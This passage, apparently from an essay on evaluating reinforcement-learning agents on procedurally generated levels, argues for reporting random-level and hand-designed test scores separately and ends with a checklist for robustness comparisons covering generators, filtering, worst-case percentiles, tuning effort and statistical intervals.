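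Random sampling still prevents a designer from favouring a method by picking individual levels, lets other researchers draw a fresh sample from the same generator, and makes statements such as the zero-failure bound possible. But neither random sampling nor running more episodes brings the generator's distribution any closer to the one a user cares about.

The Barkour results are a good reason to use both kinds of test and report their scores separately. Several recent papers do this. For example, *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) reports success on a fixed set of hand-designed physics puzzles separately from return on randomly generated ones. Averaging the two scores would require choosing another weight.

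### A reporting checklist

A paper that compares methods for robustness should state:

- the use or population that the score is meant to represent, or that there is none in particular
- the version of the generator, with every range, sampling scale and dependency between parameters, and the agent or robot on which the designer tuned them
- the rule for removing unsolvable levels and the share it removed
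- the number of levels, the episodes per level, and whether the same episodes both ranked and scored the worst levels
- success over the worst 1%, 10%, 25% and 100% of levels, and success for each condition separately
- results on a structured set that the generator didn't produce, without averaging them into the random score
- the levels each method trained on, including a baseline with an easier range
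- the training budget, whether performance was still rising at the end, and whether the score comes from the final policy or the best one seen during training
- the effort spent on tuning each method (Rutherford and colleagues used 60 tuning runs for their own method in JaxNav, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL)
- the number of training runs, an interval for every difference that the conclusions rely on, and the total number of comparisons
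- the reference scores behind any rescaling, and a file with the result of every method on every level, so that readers can apply weights of their own
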